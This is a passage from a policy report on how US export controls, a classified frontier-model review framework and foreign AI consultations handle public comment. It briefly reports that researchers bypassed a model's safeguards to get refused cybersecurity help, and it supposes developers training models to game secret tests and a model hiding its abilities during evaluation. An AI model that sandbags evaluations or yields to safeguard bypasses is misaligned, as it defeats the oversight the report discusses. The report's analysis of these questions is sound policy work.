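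Requests from outside government also led to a rule published the day after the Diffusion Rule appeared in the Federal Register. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS explained that the public had asked for more procedures for checking advanced chips. The rule was meant to help chip factories and packaging companies comply with existing controls. These companies handle chips designed by others and would know better than officials which checks they could carry out.

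The Trump administration kept the basic system, but in November 2026 it left factories fewer ways to show that a chip falls outside the strictest controls. These cases suggest that comments on an existing rule are most useful when officials still support the policy and the comments help them carry it out.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The latest of the three rules is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting the computing power of chips they are not allowed to buy. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) argues that rented chips could train models that support military and intelligence work, such as weapons development and cyber-espionage.

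Exporters must now get a licence if they know a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. National Law Review calculates that the limit equals about 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to an American company and the exporter files reports. BIS considers chips sent to these five countries unusually likely to reach prohibited users.

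BIS again took no comments beforehand. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS cited its exemption under the Export Control Reform Act.

The government had obtained some of its information about overseas data centres through enforcement. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) describes an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia. Commerce opened it in 2024 after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity that might have involved diverting chips. Officials asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, inspected the company in person and interviewed its chief executive. A criminal investigation followed in 2025. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

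Commenters can't inspect these records or judge how typical Megaspeed is. If most overseas data centres have few Chinese customers, BIS may be imposing costly checks on a whole industry because of a few companies, but the checks look more reasonable if many of the centres mainly serve Chinese customers. The government may know which is true, but a trade association in Singapore would have to rely on what its members told it.

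Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before BIS acted, over a scandal involving a former Megaspeed executive. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to that scandal. The investigation was already about two years old, so the scandal explains the rule's timing better than it explains the concern behind it. Neither public comment nor a change of administration explains the timing.

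Agencies may also have disagreed about issuing the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) infers this from the role of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council in writing it.

### What commenters can still tell BIS

Some of the strongest objections can be made entirely from public documents. WilmerHale, for example, questions whether BIS has the legal power to impose every part of the rule. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was not subject to export controls, because the provider did not ship anything to the user. It had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, and that bill would have been unnecessary if BIS already had the power. Congress has not passed the bill.

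BIS also claims that a 2023 control already imposed part of the restriction, by requiring a licence if a company based in China was going to remotely use more than half of a data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS advises companies that have broken this requirement to report themselves. Many companies had read the control more narrowly, and National Law Review treats the new reading as retroactive.

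This claim could discourage the commenters who know the most. A data centre operator that rents chips to Chinese companies could tell BIS what they use the chips for and how hard it would be to separate them from other customers. But those details might give BIS evidence of a violation. BIS lets companies file confidential information if they also supply a public version. Confidentiality protects the information from competitors but not from BIS, and it prevents other commenters from checking the company's claims.

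Operators could still give useful advice about the limit on computing power without describing individual customers. BIS adds together the power that "linked data centers" provide to restricted companies. Suppose the limit is 12 million units on BIS's scale, and an operator's three sites each provide these companies with 5 million. Each site is below the limit, but if the three share work as a single system, their total is 15 million and the control applies. BIS can calculate that total but may not know how much separating the sites would cost the operator. Morrison Foerster identifies the limit and the method of adding sites together as key subjects for comments.

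Companies could also point out effects that BIS might not have intended. Holland & Knight warns that the rule will immediately disrupt Israel-based chip designers' work unless they already have approved status, because they cannot qualify for the alternative, "authorized" status. If BIS did not intend this, a comment period could have exposed the problem before the rule took effect.

Data centres that already provide significant computing power to restricted companies have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. That deadline is 29 days after comments close. BIS could change the requirement in that time, but the export-control exemption means it has no general duty to answer their comments first.

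## What happened when the United States kept its review criteria secret?

BIS published each of its AI rules, so companies could at least read what they had to obey. By August 2026, officials had finished a framework for reviewing frontier models under Executive Order 14409, but they have not published it. They briefed selected companies on the framework, while other developers had to decide whether to take part without having read it. Groups from the left and the right asked the White House to release the text.

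### What the order provides

The order is public, but published accounts disagree about who builds its classified benchmark and sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model". SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* names only the NSA, while Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* names the NSA and CISA. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the Treasury works with both, and the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) adds NIST.

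The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the job jointly to the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War acting through the NSA's director, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through CISA's director. Davis Wright Tremaine's account is the closest to this text. The officials only have to consult NIST, so its testing center, CAISI, may have had little say in the benchmark.

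The NSA's director makes the final "determination" after consulting other officials. The wording doesn't make clear whether this means setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model has reached it, or both.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who will receive the model early. The order counts the government's 30 days of access back from release to the trusted partners, though news reports usually count them back from public release. A developer could give officials a model on 1 March, give it to trusted partners on 31 March, and release it to the public in May without breaking the 30-day limit, because the order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model before the public does.

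Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This doesn't rule out blocking a model, because section 5 expressly preserves any powers officials have under other laws. Section 5 also prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court, so a developer who thinks the NSA's director has misjudged its model can't sue under the order.

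The order describes only the benchmarking process as classified. It does not tell officials to keep the framework secret.

Technology executives objected to the order in May, but it is unclear how much their objections changed it. SiliconANGLE reported that the final version was narrower than the one Trump had planned to sign, while *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes it as nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. The two accounts could both be right, because changing one number or verb can narrow an order considerably.

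### The suspension of Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those other powers. BIS required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, its most powerful models. Fortune (2026) reported that the requirement also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

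Commerce began to relax the restriction on 26 June. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) reports that on 30 June Lutnick told Anthropic it no longer needed a licence for either model. Anthropic promised to restore Fable 5 worldwide the next day, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

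Reports give different lengths for the suspension because the licence requirement lasted 18 days, but most users waited 19 days for Fable 5 to return. "Nearly three weeks" describes either period.

The government did not publish its order or its reasons, according to Just Security. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* describes reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same tasks and that people defending computer systems did them routinely. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. An anonymous White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" after officials had spent hours begging the company to cooperate.

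The security experts were well placed to judge whether the reported tasks were routine, but they couldn't know whether the government had found something worse. Anthropic may not have known either. According to Greenberg Traurig, the company said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

Outsiders also couldn't tell what had satisfied officials by the end of June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic had addressed the risks. Fortune reported that when the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Another developer could not learn from that explanation what its own model would have to do.

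### Did Commerce have the power to do this?

Bloomberg published the June letter four days after Anthropic received it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies it as an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Officials can send one without writing a general rule or asking for comment.

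The letter relied partly on a regulation about military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia and China. But the letter applied to foreign nationals from every country, and it did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

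Commerce also had to treat access to a model as an export. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country (a "deemed export"). But someone who uses Fable types a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code, and BIS had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

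Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with software. A skilled person can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the deemed-export rule does not cover that version. This comparison makes the distillation argument look weak, at least for foreign nationals inside the United States. The essay calls the directive's legal backing "novel and uncertain", which seems fair.

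A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the licence requirement a week later.

In a letter of 18 June, four members of the House had already asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that, in their reading, the Export Control Reform Act requires before officials control an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, signed the letter. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export controls from the general duty to invite comment, so this separate process could be one of the few ways left for the public to be heard.

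They also asked what tests the decision was based on, whether other models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would need to do to get the restriction lifted. They offered to discuss the matter in a classified meeting if necessary. None of their questions required officials to publish instructions for getting around Fable's safeguards.

Officials who believe people are about to misuse a model can't wait 30 days for comments. But if Commerce had published its reasons, as agencies must under the "good cause" exception, Anthropic's competitors and customers could have checked whether those reasons applied to other models.

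### Who saw the framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the framework. A White House official told Semafor that they met the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two days after the deadline, the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it.

Trump had told officials to design the framework "with AI developers", but Semafor's sources said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before a briefing on 4 August. The companies probably recognised much of it, because people expected it to resemble the tests the government was already running. But if the sources were right, even the largest developers learned the details only after officials had finished the framework.

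Officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of these conversations, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Semafor reported that people in the industry worried that companies that weren't briefed might not volunteer for reviews they knew too little about.

Some details of the framework leaked. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) repeats what three people connected to the order told Axios. They said that the framework covers only closed models, that developers place their models in secure environments for the review, and that company employees have limited use of them for 30 days. They also said that the framework and the tests would remain classified. Because this information is second-hand and the sources are anonymous, a company would be unwise to plan a release around it.

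On 9 September, 28 organisations sent Trump a letter asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties organisation. The signatories included the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen, which are on the left, and Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which are on the right. The 28 organisations accepted that officials might have good reason to withhold some parts, but wanted the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details" published.

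That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model for review and found the process "productive". He disclosed this voluntarily. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor a developer has to publish a review's result or even disclose that one took place.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued to obtain it. The government handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that they revealed the policy only "very partly". A month later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that it was still unknown which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. The last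 question matters for UK AISI, which also tests models before release.

The White House has since announced other voluntary measures more publicly. On 29 September, six companies signed a one-page accord on internal safety controls and outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 4 October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, which is supposed to work with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and companies, and to report within 120 days. On 3 December, the White House published deadlines for parts of the accord, including 31 December for companies to hire outside auditors. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* mentions no plan to release the framework.

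### Which parts need to be secret?

The White House did not answer when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private. The most likely security argument is that adversaries could learn what American tests detect. Officials could also argue that only those who join a voluntary scheme need to read its terms. The strength of both arguments depends on what the government would publish.

| Part of the review | How publication could do harm | How outsiders could use it |
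|---|---|---|
| Test items | Developers could train models to pass them, and attackers could learn which methods the government looks for | To check whether the tests measure real danger |
| Criteria for a covered model | A developer might aim to stay just below the threshold | To predict which models are covered and argue for a different threshold |
| Procedure | Probably little, apart from security arrangements | To see who decides, how long it takes and how to challenge a mistake |
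| Results | Attackers could learn of weaknesses that nobody has fixed | To judge a model's risks and compare it with others |

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test items. Suppose one item requires a model to find a hidden flaw in a program that controls water pumps. A developer who knew this could train the model on similar programs, and officials could then learn little about its general ability from a high score. A developer who wanted to avoid designation could train the model to fail that item. If real pump software had the same flaw, publishing the test could also help an attacker. Even a list of topics might help a foreign intelligence service, because omissions could show which kinds of attack the NSA had overlooked.

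Officials could publish a threshold without revealing any of this. For example, they could define a covered model as one that can break into a well-defended company network without human help, but keep secret the networks they use to test it. A developer could then judge roughly whether its model was close to the threshold, and a security expert could argue that the definition was too strict or too lenient.

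De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the US government has for decades published thresholds in its export rules, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer, while keeping its assessment methods classified. The comparison with frontier AI rules is useful but imperfect, because a company can read the length of an encryption key from its own design, but whether a network counts as "a well-defended company network" is open to argument. Developers would still need to ask officials about borderline models, but the framework already gives them a way to do so.

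Developers might try to keep a model just below a published threshold. If the threshold limits computing power, a company can stay below it and still produce a dangerous model by training more efficiently. But staying below a limit on hacking ability means releasing a model that is worse at hacking, which is roughly what officials want. The exception would be a model that hides its ability during the test, and keeping the test items secret helps with that problem more than keeping the criteria secret.

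Secrecy about procedure is the hardest to defend. Developers planning a release need to know whether they can appeal against a designation and what happens if officials haven't finished their review after 30 days, and an attacker gains almost nothing from learning this.

Whether officials should publish results depends mostly on timing. They have a good reason to withhold an unpatched vulnerability, and some reason to wait before describing what an unreleased model can do. Once the model is released, anyone can probe it, so a general account of its abilities, like those UK AISI publishes, gives attackers less new information.

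The argument that the scheme is voluntary also has limits. A company can't make an informed choice to join a scheme whose terms it hasn't seen. The scheme affects people outside it too, because its trusted partners get a powerful tool before anyone else. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives the hypothetical example of an administration that secretly grants early access to the Republican National Committee but not to the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that officials have done this, but without published rules for choosing partners, outsiders would have trouble detecting it.

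### Is the review voluntary in practice?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". The Center for American Progress, which usually disagrees with R Street about regulation, reached the same conclusion. (Conner wrote its article as well as the later list of open questions, so the two are not independent assessments.)

Their best evidence is the release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, with Anthropic's restrictions still partly in force, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI said the government had asked it to do this, and Altman called it "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" to release the model broadly.

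A licensing system requires permission and penalises people who act without it. Anthropic literally needed permission for 18 days. OpenAI received only a request, but two weeks earlier it had seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market. "De facto licensing" is a fair description of how officials treated the two companies during those weeks.

It is less certain that the framework continued this practice. Both episodes happened before officials finished the framework, and neither shows what would happen now to a company that declined a review. Altman's praise for the Astra review suggests cooperation, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill might praise the process even if it had not cooperated willingly. Publishing the framework would help settle the question, because a licensing system would probably have some provision for refusals.

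The Center also calls the June suspension a stark contradiction of the order's clause on licensing. The suspension does contradict the spirit of the clause, but probably not its wording, because the clause limits only section 3 of the order and Commerce relied on export law. The Center accepts that the government's action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It is concerned about the lack of published rules and court review, especially because the administration was already in a separate legal fight with Anthropic.

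Secrecy may also give large developers an advantage, as the coalition argued. The companies at the briefing could plan a release around the review and learn what worried officials. A smaller competitor might train a model for a year before discovering that the review covered it. If the framework really exempts open models, many smaller developers have nothing to prepare for, but they need to see that in an official document. The advantage is plausible, though no one has shown that a developer lost business because of it.

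### Is a voluntary framework a rule?

The exemption for presidential orders doesn't explain why the framework had no comment period, because Trump told agencies to design it.

The framework probably fits the Administrative Procedure Act's definition of a rule, which includes any agency statement with future effect that sets out policy or procedure. But officials very likely had no duty to invite comment. They could rely on the Act's exemptions for policy statements, rules of agency procedure, or military functions, since the NSA is part of the Department of War.

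A court might view the scheme differently if companies couldn't realistically refuse to take part. American judges sometimes treat guidance as a binding rule when an agency applies it as one, whatever the agency calls it. A challenger would need evidence that officials punished companies for declining, which is hard to collect when participants don't have to identify themselves.

The demand for publication may have a firmer legal basis than a demand for public comment. The Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to publish their general policies and procedures, with exceptions that include properly classified information. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology similarly told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. Whether the government must publish the framework may depend on whether officials have formally classified all of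 it and can justify classifying its procedures.

The law doesn't prevent officials from consulting voluntarily. The EU's code of practice is optional too, and the AI Office published three drafts of it.

### What the public could have told officials

Commenters could have said little about the right score on a test they had not seen, but they knew more about the consequences of a threshold. Even without knowing how any model scored, the cybersecurity leaders who wrote about Fable could have told officials beforehand which tasks defenders perform every day. If a proposed threshold covered those tasks, officials would have learned that it would apply to ordinary security tools as well as dangerous models.

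Engineers at online services could have warned that a restriction on foreign nationals would shut down a model for Americans too, because services don't usually know their users' nationality. Perhaps officials understood this in June and thought the shutdown was worth it. Anthropic could also have told them privately. But the companies that relied on Fable and lost it without notice could have described the harm better.

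The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models. They could have told officials whether early access would help them. A hospital with one computer technician might be unable to use a frontier model to find flaws in its systems, or to fix any it found. It might prefer officials to give the model to its software supplier. The NSA is unlikely to know how many hospitals are in that position.

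Researchers could have questioned the reported exemption for open models. If open models stay about six months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, as UK AISI's tests suggested, an open model could soon match a closed one that had gone through the full review. Officials may have thought reviewing open models was impractical or would discourage American developers from releasing them. Commenters could have challenged either reason if they had known about it.

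A 30-day comment period would have used half of the 60 days officials had, and they still had classified tests to prepare. But they could have published a short description of the procedure in June while they worked on the tests. They could also have released an unclassified version in August and taken comments after companies began using it, as BIS did with its chip rules. Because the framework is voluntary, they could have revised it without asking companies to undo legally required work.

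## Do regulators with more technical capacity consult differently?

The officials who wrote the unpublished US framework could test frontier models, and they did not ask for public comment. The experts who drafted the EU's code had few ways to check what developers told them, and they took comments on three drafts. This contrast suggests the hypothesis that regulators that can test models ask narrower questions and rely less on comment, while those that can't test them use consultation to learn basic facts.

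Consultations in the UK, California, Australia and China only weakly support the hypothesis that regulators with more technical capacity consult differently. Most took place before the government could do much testing of AI models, and officials sometimes narrowed their questions without gaining any ability to test.

Technical capacity depends on a regulator's staff, budget, access to models and record of completed tests. A regulator can be strong on one and weak on another. The AI Office has strong legal powers but has had little time to use them, while UK AISI has tested models for about three years without any power to require access to them.

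The rule for weighting comments gives some reason to expect the hypothesis to hold. Better tests reduce the weight that comments about danger deserve, but not the weight that comments about cost deserve. A better-equipped regulator should therefore change what it asks about, though it has little reason to stop consulting.

Capacity could also have the opposite effect, because officials who can check technical comments get more out of them and so have more reason to invite them. Suppose a researcher writes that a government test underrates models because it gives them too little computing power. A regulator with its own testers can rerun the test with a higher limit, while one without testers can only file the comment or ask a developer whether it is right.

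### Staff, money and tests

Britain put £100 million into a frontier AI taskforce in 2023, and that November the taskforce became the institute now called UK AISI. Congress allowed the American institute that became CAISI up to $10 million for 2024. The difference in output looks much smaller. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. UK AISI's first trends report, published in December 2025, drew on research into more than 30 systems, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). These counts are a poor measure of effort because an evaluation may take anywhere from a day to several months.

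The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists. The total is therefore a poor guide to how many of them could design a test or spot a flaw in a developer's results.

New York is starting with much less technical capacity. DIGIT, which will implement the RAISE Act, announced its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. That was just over three months before the law takes effect. Financial regulators with experience of cybersecurity and AI were already working on it, and more staff were due to join. Large developers must pay regulatory fees called assessments.

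Most of New York's testing capacity will be outside DIGIT. A new centre at Binghamton University, part of the state's university system, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. The Paypers reports that the centre is backed by $55 million in donations and capital.

### The United Kingdom

The British government published a white paper on AI regulation on 29 March 2023 and took comments for 12 weeks. It proposed that existing regulators, such as those for finance and communications, should apply five broad principles to AI in their own fields. The government's reply to the consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), reports 409 written responses, of which 359 remained after officials removed duplicates, blanks and spam. Officials also spoke to 364 people, 278 of them at 19 roundtables.

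The white paper asked 33 questions. Twelve offered a fixed choice of answers, and many asked whether people agreed with a design the government had already chosen. One question asked whether measuring computing power could help to govern foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. Half of those who answered thought computing power was an inadequate guide, and some wanted officials to look at a model's capabilities instead.

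The government accepted that computing power was an imperfect measure, but replied that some controls might have to apply before anyone knows what a model can do. Officials might therefore need to forecast a model's capabilities from computing power and benchmark results. The two sides could debate the measure without commenters having access to an unreleased model or the government revealing any secrets.

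The government also asked for facts that only the respondents had. It asked businesses how they managed AI risks, and nearly half of the organisations that answered said they used risk assessments. It asked regulators what support they would need, and they reported very uneven expertise. More than a quarter of the regulators who answered said more knowledge of AI would help them apply the principles.

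The regulators' answers seem to have changed the policy. The white paper had suggested a central pool of AI experts for regulators to share, and most respondents liked the idea. But feedback from the regulators, who would use the support, showed that they needed tools and skills for their own fields. The government gave this more weight than the majority view, announcing a £10 million fund and saying it would look for something more effective than the pool.

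Fixed questions also miss some of what respondents want to say. Of the 177 emailed responses, 88 went beyond the government's questions or didn't refer to them. Officials used these in their summaries but left them out when calculating what share of respondents held a given view. If a well-informed regulator asks narrower questions, more of what people want to tell it will probably fall outside them and go uncounted.

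The timing fits the hypothesis but doesn't confirm it, because governments often follow a broad consultation with narrower ones whether or not they have gained technical capacity in between. Comments closed in June 2023, about five months before the testing institute opened. When officials replied in February 2024, with the institute in place, they planned "targeted consultations" on a register of AI risks and on how to evaluate the new system.

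Britain's testers have since become some of the best informed in the world, but the government still hasn't introduced a frontier AI bill. Its 2024 consultation response said that developers of the most capable models would eventually need binding duties, but that it would legislate only "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reports that a new government promised in 2024 to legislate but had not done so a year later.

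This reluctance predates the institute, so testing is probably not its cause. Ritchie and colleagues trace it to 2016, when a parliamentary committee wanted further study before any regulation of AI. Two years later, a House of Lords committee judged existing rules sufficient. The institute does give ministers a reason to wait, because they can say they are still learning, but they can hardly claim to know too little to ask the public about a draft law.

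### California and New York

California used an expert report to prepare its frontier AI law. In September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier bill, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders to advise the state. According to the final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the group posted a draft online in March 2025 with a feedback form and received more than 60 submissions. Universities, businesses and nonprofits each sent at least a quarter of them. The group published the final report on 17 June.

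Commenters supplied information that the draft lacked on newer evidence of risks, the growth of company safety frameworks, and whether companies had kept their voluntary commitments. The final version has several new paragraphs on evidence of frontier risks. Under the hypothesis, consultation should work this way when a government can't test models. But the writers included leading AI scientists, so even an expert panel can fall behind within months and need outsiders to bring it up to date.

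Bommasani and colleagues list the changes they made and summarise the comments without naming the commenters. Some changes match comments closely. Several people wrote that disclosure should serve a clear purpose, and the final report emphasises that transparency is most valuable when someone can act on it. Others asked how new whistleblower protections would relate to existing ones, and the final report adds a discussion of protection for people who are not employees.

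Commenters disagreed about using computing power to decide which developers a law should cover. Some called such thresholds necessary, and others wanted a stronger rejection of them. The final report strengthened its criticism of relying on computing power alone. The writers say they also made changes because of their own further review and the speed of events, so a change that matches a comment wasn't necessarily caused by it. They kept their own view on many of the criticisms but published those criticisms as "valuable alternative perspectives".

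Several commenters doubted that California had the technical expertise to regulate AI, citing its past difficulties with digital technology. A few doubted that meaningful oversight was possible at all. Others suggested ways to build the state's expertise or wanted flexible rules that would demand less of it. Testing a model is unlikely to reveal a regulator's own weaknesses, and others may notice them before the regulator does.

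The legislature passed SB 53 a few months later. Like the report, the law calls for transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, but it departs from the report's advice on whom to cover. The report had warned against relying on computing power alone and against ordinary measures of company size. SB 53 uses computing power to identify frontier developers and annual revenue to identify the large ones. The legislators may have had good reasons, such as needing a test that companies can apply easily, but people who had persuaded the experts still had to persuade the legislators.

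The final report also put more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition of the incidents that developers must report, so that officials would not receive more reports than they could handle. SB 53 has a narrow definition, which the attack on Hugging Face did not meet. The report recommended reviewing the criteria regularly and suggested that the state might let agencies widen them. That suggestion now looks more important than it probably did in 2025.

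SB 53 leaves little for agencies to decide by rulemaking. The Office of Emergency Services may adopt regulations that let developers follow certain federal reporting rules instead of the state's. The Department of Technology recommends new definitions, but only the legislature can enact them. The department must consider outside input in its annual review, so the review may still give the public more influence over the law than a formal comment period would.

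New York has given its regulator more power. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* reports that the Act lets the new office, DIGIT, make rules. But Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature negotiated the main thresholds. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and Hochul signed it that December after securing changes, which became law in March 2026 and introduced the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's. DIGIT's future experts and people who comment on its rules cannot change those thresholds without a new law.

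DIGIT's parent department has issued guidance with a registration deadline of 1 January 2027 for large developers and quarterly deadlines for their summaries of internal risks, according to National Law Review. New York agencies must ordinarily allow at least 60 days for comment on a proposed binding rule and publish an assessment of the comments.

DIGIT will get most of its basic facts from sources other than consultation. Developers have to send it incident reports, risk summaries and disclosure statements, and members of the public can report suspected incidents at any time. According to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*, a bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 would also require annual outside audits, a senior officer's certification of filings, and quarterly reports on research that AI systems carry out. The hypothesis doesn't account for the possibility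 that a government that can't test models can order companies to supply facts instead of relying on consultation for them.

### Australia

Australia's government consulted on safe and responsible AI in mid-2023, when it had no institute for testing frontier models. Consistent with the hypothesis, it asked basic questions in its discussion paper, such as which AI risks existing law failed to cover. It also asked for value judgments, including whether it should ban any high-risk uses. The 510 submissions and the government's interim response led to a second consultation.

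In September 2024 the industry department published ten proposed duties, which it called guardrails, for high-risk uses of AI and for general-purpose models. It gave people four weeks to comment. Officials now asked much narrower questions about how to define high risk and which of three legal routes to use: amending existing laws one field at a time, passing a framework law to adapt them together, or passing a single AI Act.

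Australia still had no testing institute, so better tests can't explain why its questions became narrower. Officials had read the earlier submissions, studied foreign laws and chosen a general direction. This is strong evidence against inferring too much from a consultation's wording, since a government may ask narrow questions simply because it has reached a later stage of policymaking.

The Australian government held two rounds of consultation on compulsory guardrails but did not turn the proposals into law. Its National AI Plan, published in December 2025, relied on existing laws and sector regulators instead. The plan also included A$29.9 million for an AI safety institute, due to open in early 2026. The government therefore decided to build a testing body after it had consulted on the rules.

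### China

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and accepted comments until 10 May. It issued the final measures with six other government bodies in July, and they took effect on 15 August.

The draft would have required companies to ensure that their training data was true and accurate, which is close to impossible for a model trained on much of the internet. The final measures instead require companies to take effective steps to improve the data. The draft also gave companies three months to retrain a model to stop it repeating prohibited output, but the final text dropped that deadline. The final text exempted organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in China. The draft required security assessments for services offered to the public generally, while the final measures require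 them only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

The changes fit the idea that officials new to a technology use consultation to learn basic facts, since an engineer could have told the regulator that several of the original duties were unworkable. But the six other bodies included the economic planning agency and the science ministry, which had their own reasons to help Chinese companies catch up with American ones. The regulator explained the final measures in a question-and-answer statement but didn't publish the comments, so outsiders can't tell whether commenters or other ministries persuaded it to make the changes.

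The regulator has since gained experience and a steady flow of information from companies' assessments and filings, but its comment periods have stayed at about a month. It took comments on a draft about labelling AI-generated content from mid-September to mid-October 2024, and on a draft about human-like AI companions from late December 2025 to late January 2026. If better information had made it less interested in comments, it might have shortened the periods or stopped publishing drafts. It may value the comments, or it may follow the same procedure whatever it knows.

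The World Internet Conference lists four sets of Chinese AI rules or official guidance, covering generative services, labelling, human-like interaction and agents. None is mainly about the dangers that UK AISI and CAISI test for, such as AI helping people make weapons. A Chinese standards committee covered weapons misuse and loss of control in a safety framework it published in 2024 and revised in 2025, but the framework doesn't bind developers. China's practice is therefore better evidence about consultation on AI products than on frontier risks.

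### The cases side by side

The table records each government's capacity when it consulted, because a testing body that opened later could not have affected the questions.

| Case | Capacity at the time | Rulemaking power | Form of consultation | Time allowed | Responses | Published reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK white paper, 2023 | Taskforce starting up; no institute until November | New frontier duties would need a law; testers make no rules | White paper with 33 questions, and meetings | 12 weeks | 409 in writing | Yes, grouped by question |
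| California expert report, 2025 | Expert writers, but no state testing programme | None; the report was advice | Draft with an online form | Final text three months after draft | More than 60 | Yes, with a list of changes |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025–26 | DIGIT still hiring in late 2026 | DIGIT can make rules | Governor and legislature negotiated the Act; agency rules need comment | At least 60 days for an ordinary proposed rule | None yet to compare | State law requires one for agency rules |
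| Australia, 2023 | No testing institute | Compulsory guardrails would need a law | Discussion paper and 12 meetings | Two months | 510 | Yes, an interim response |
| China, 2023 | New to generative AI; assessments came with the rule | The regulator can issue binding measures | Published draft | 30 days | No published total | Official explanation, but no account of comments |
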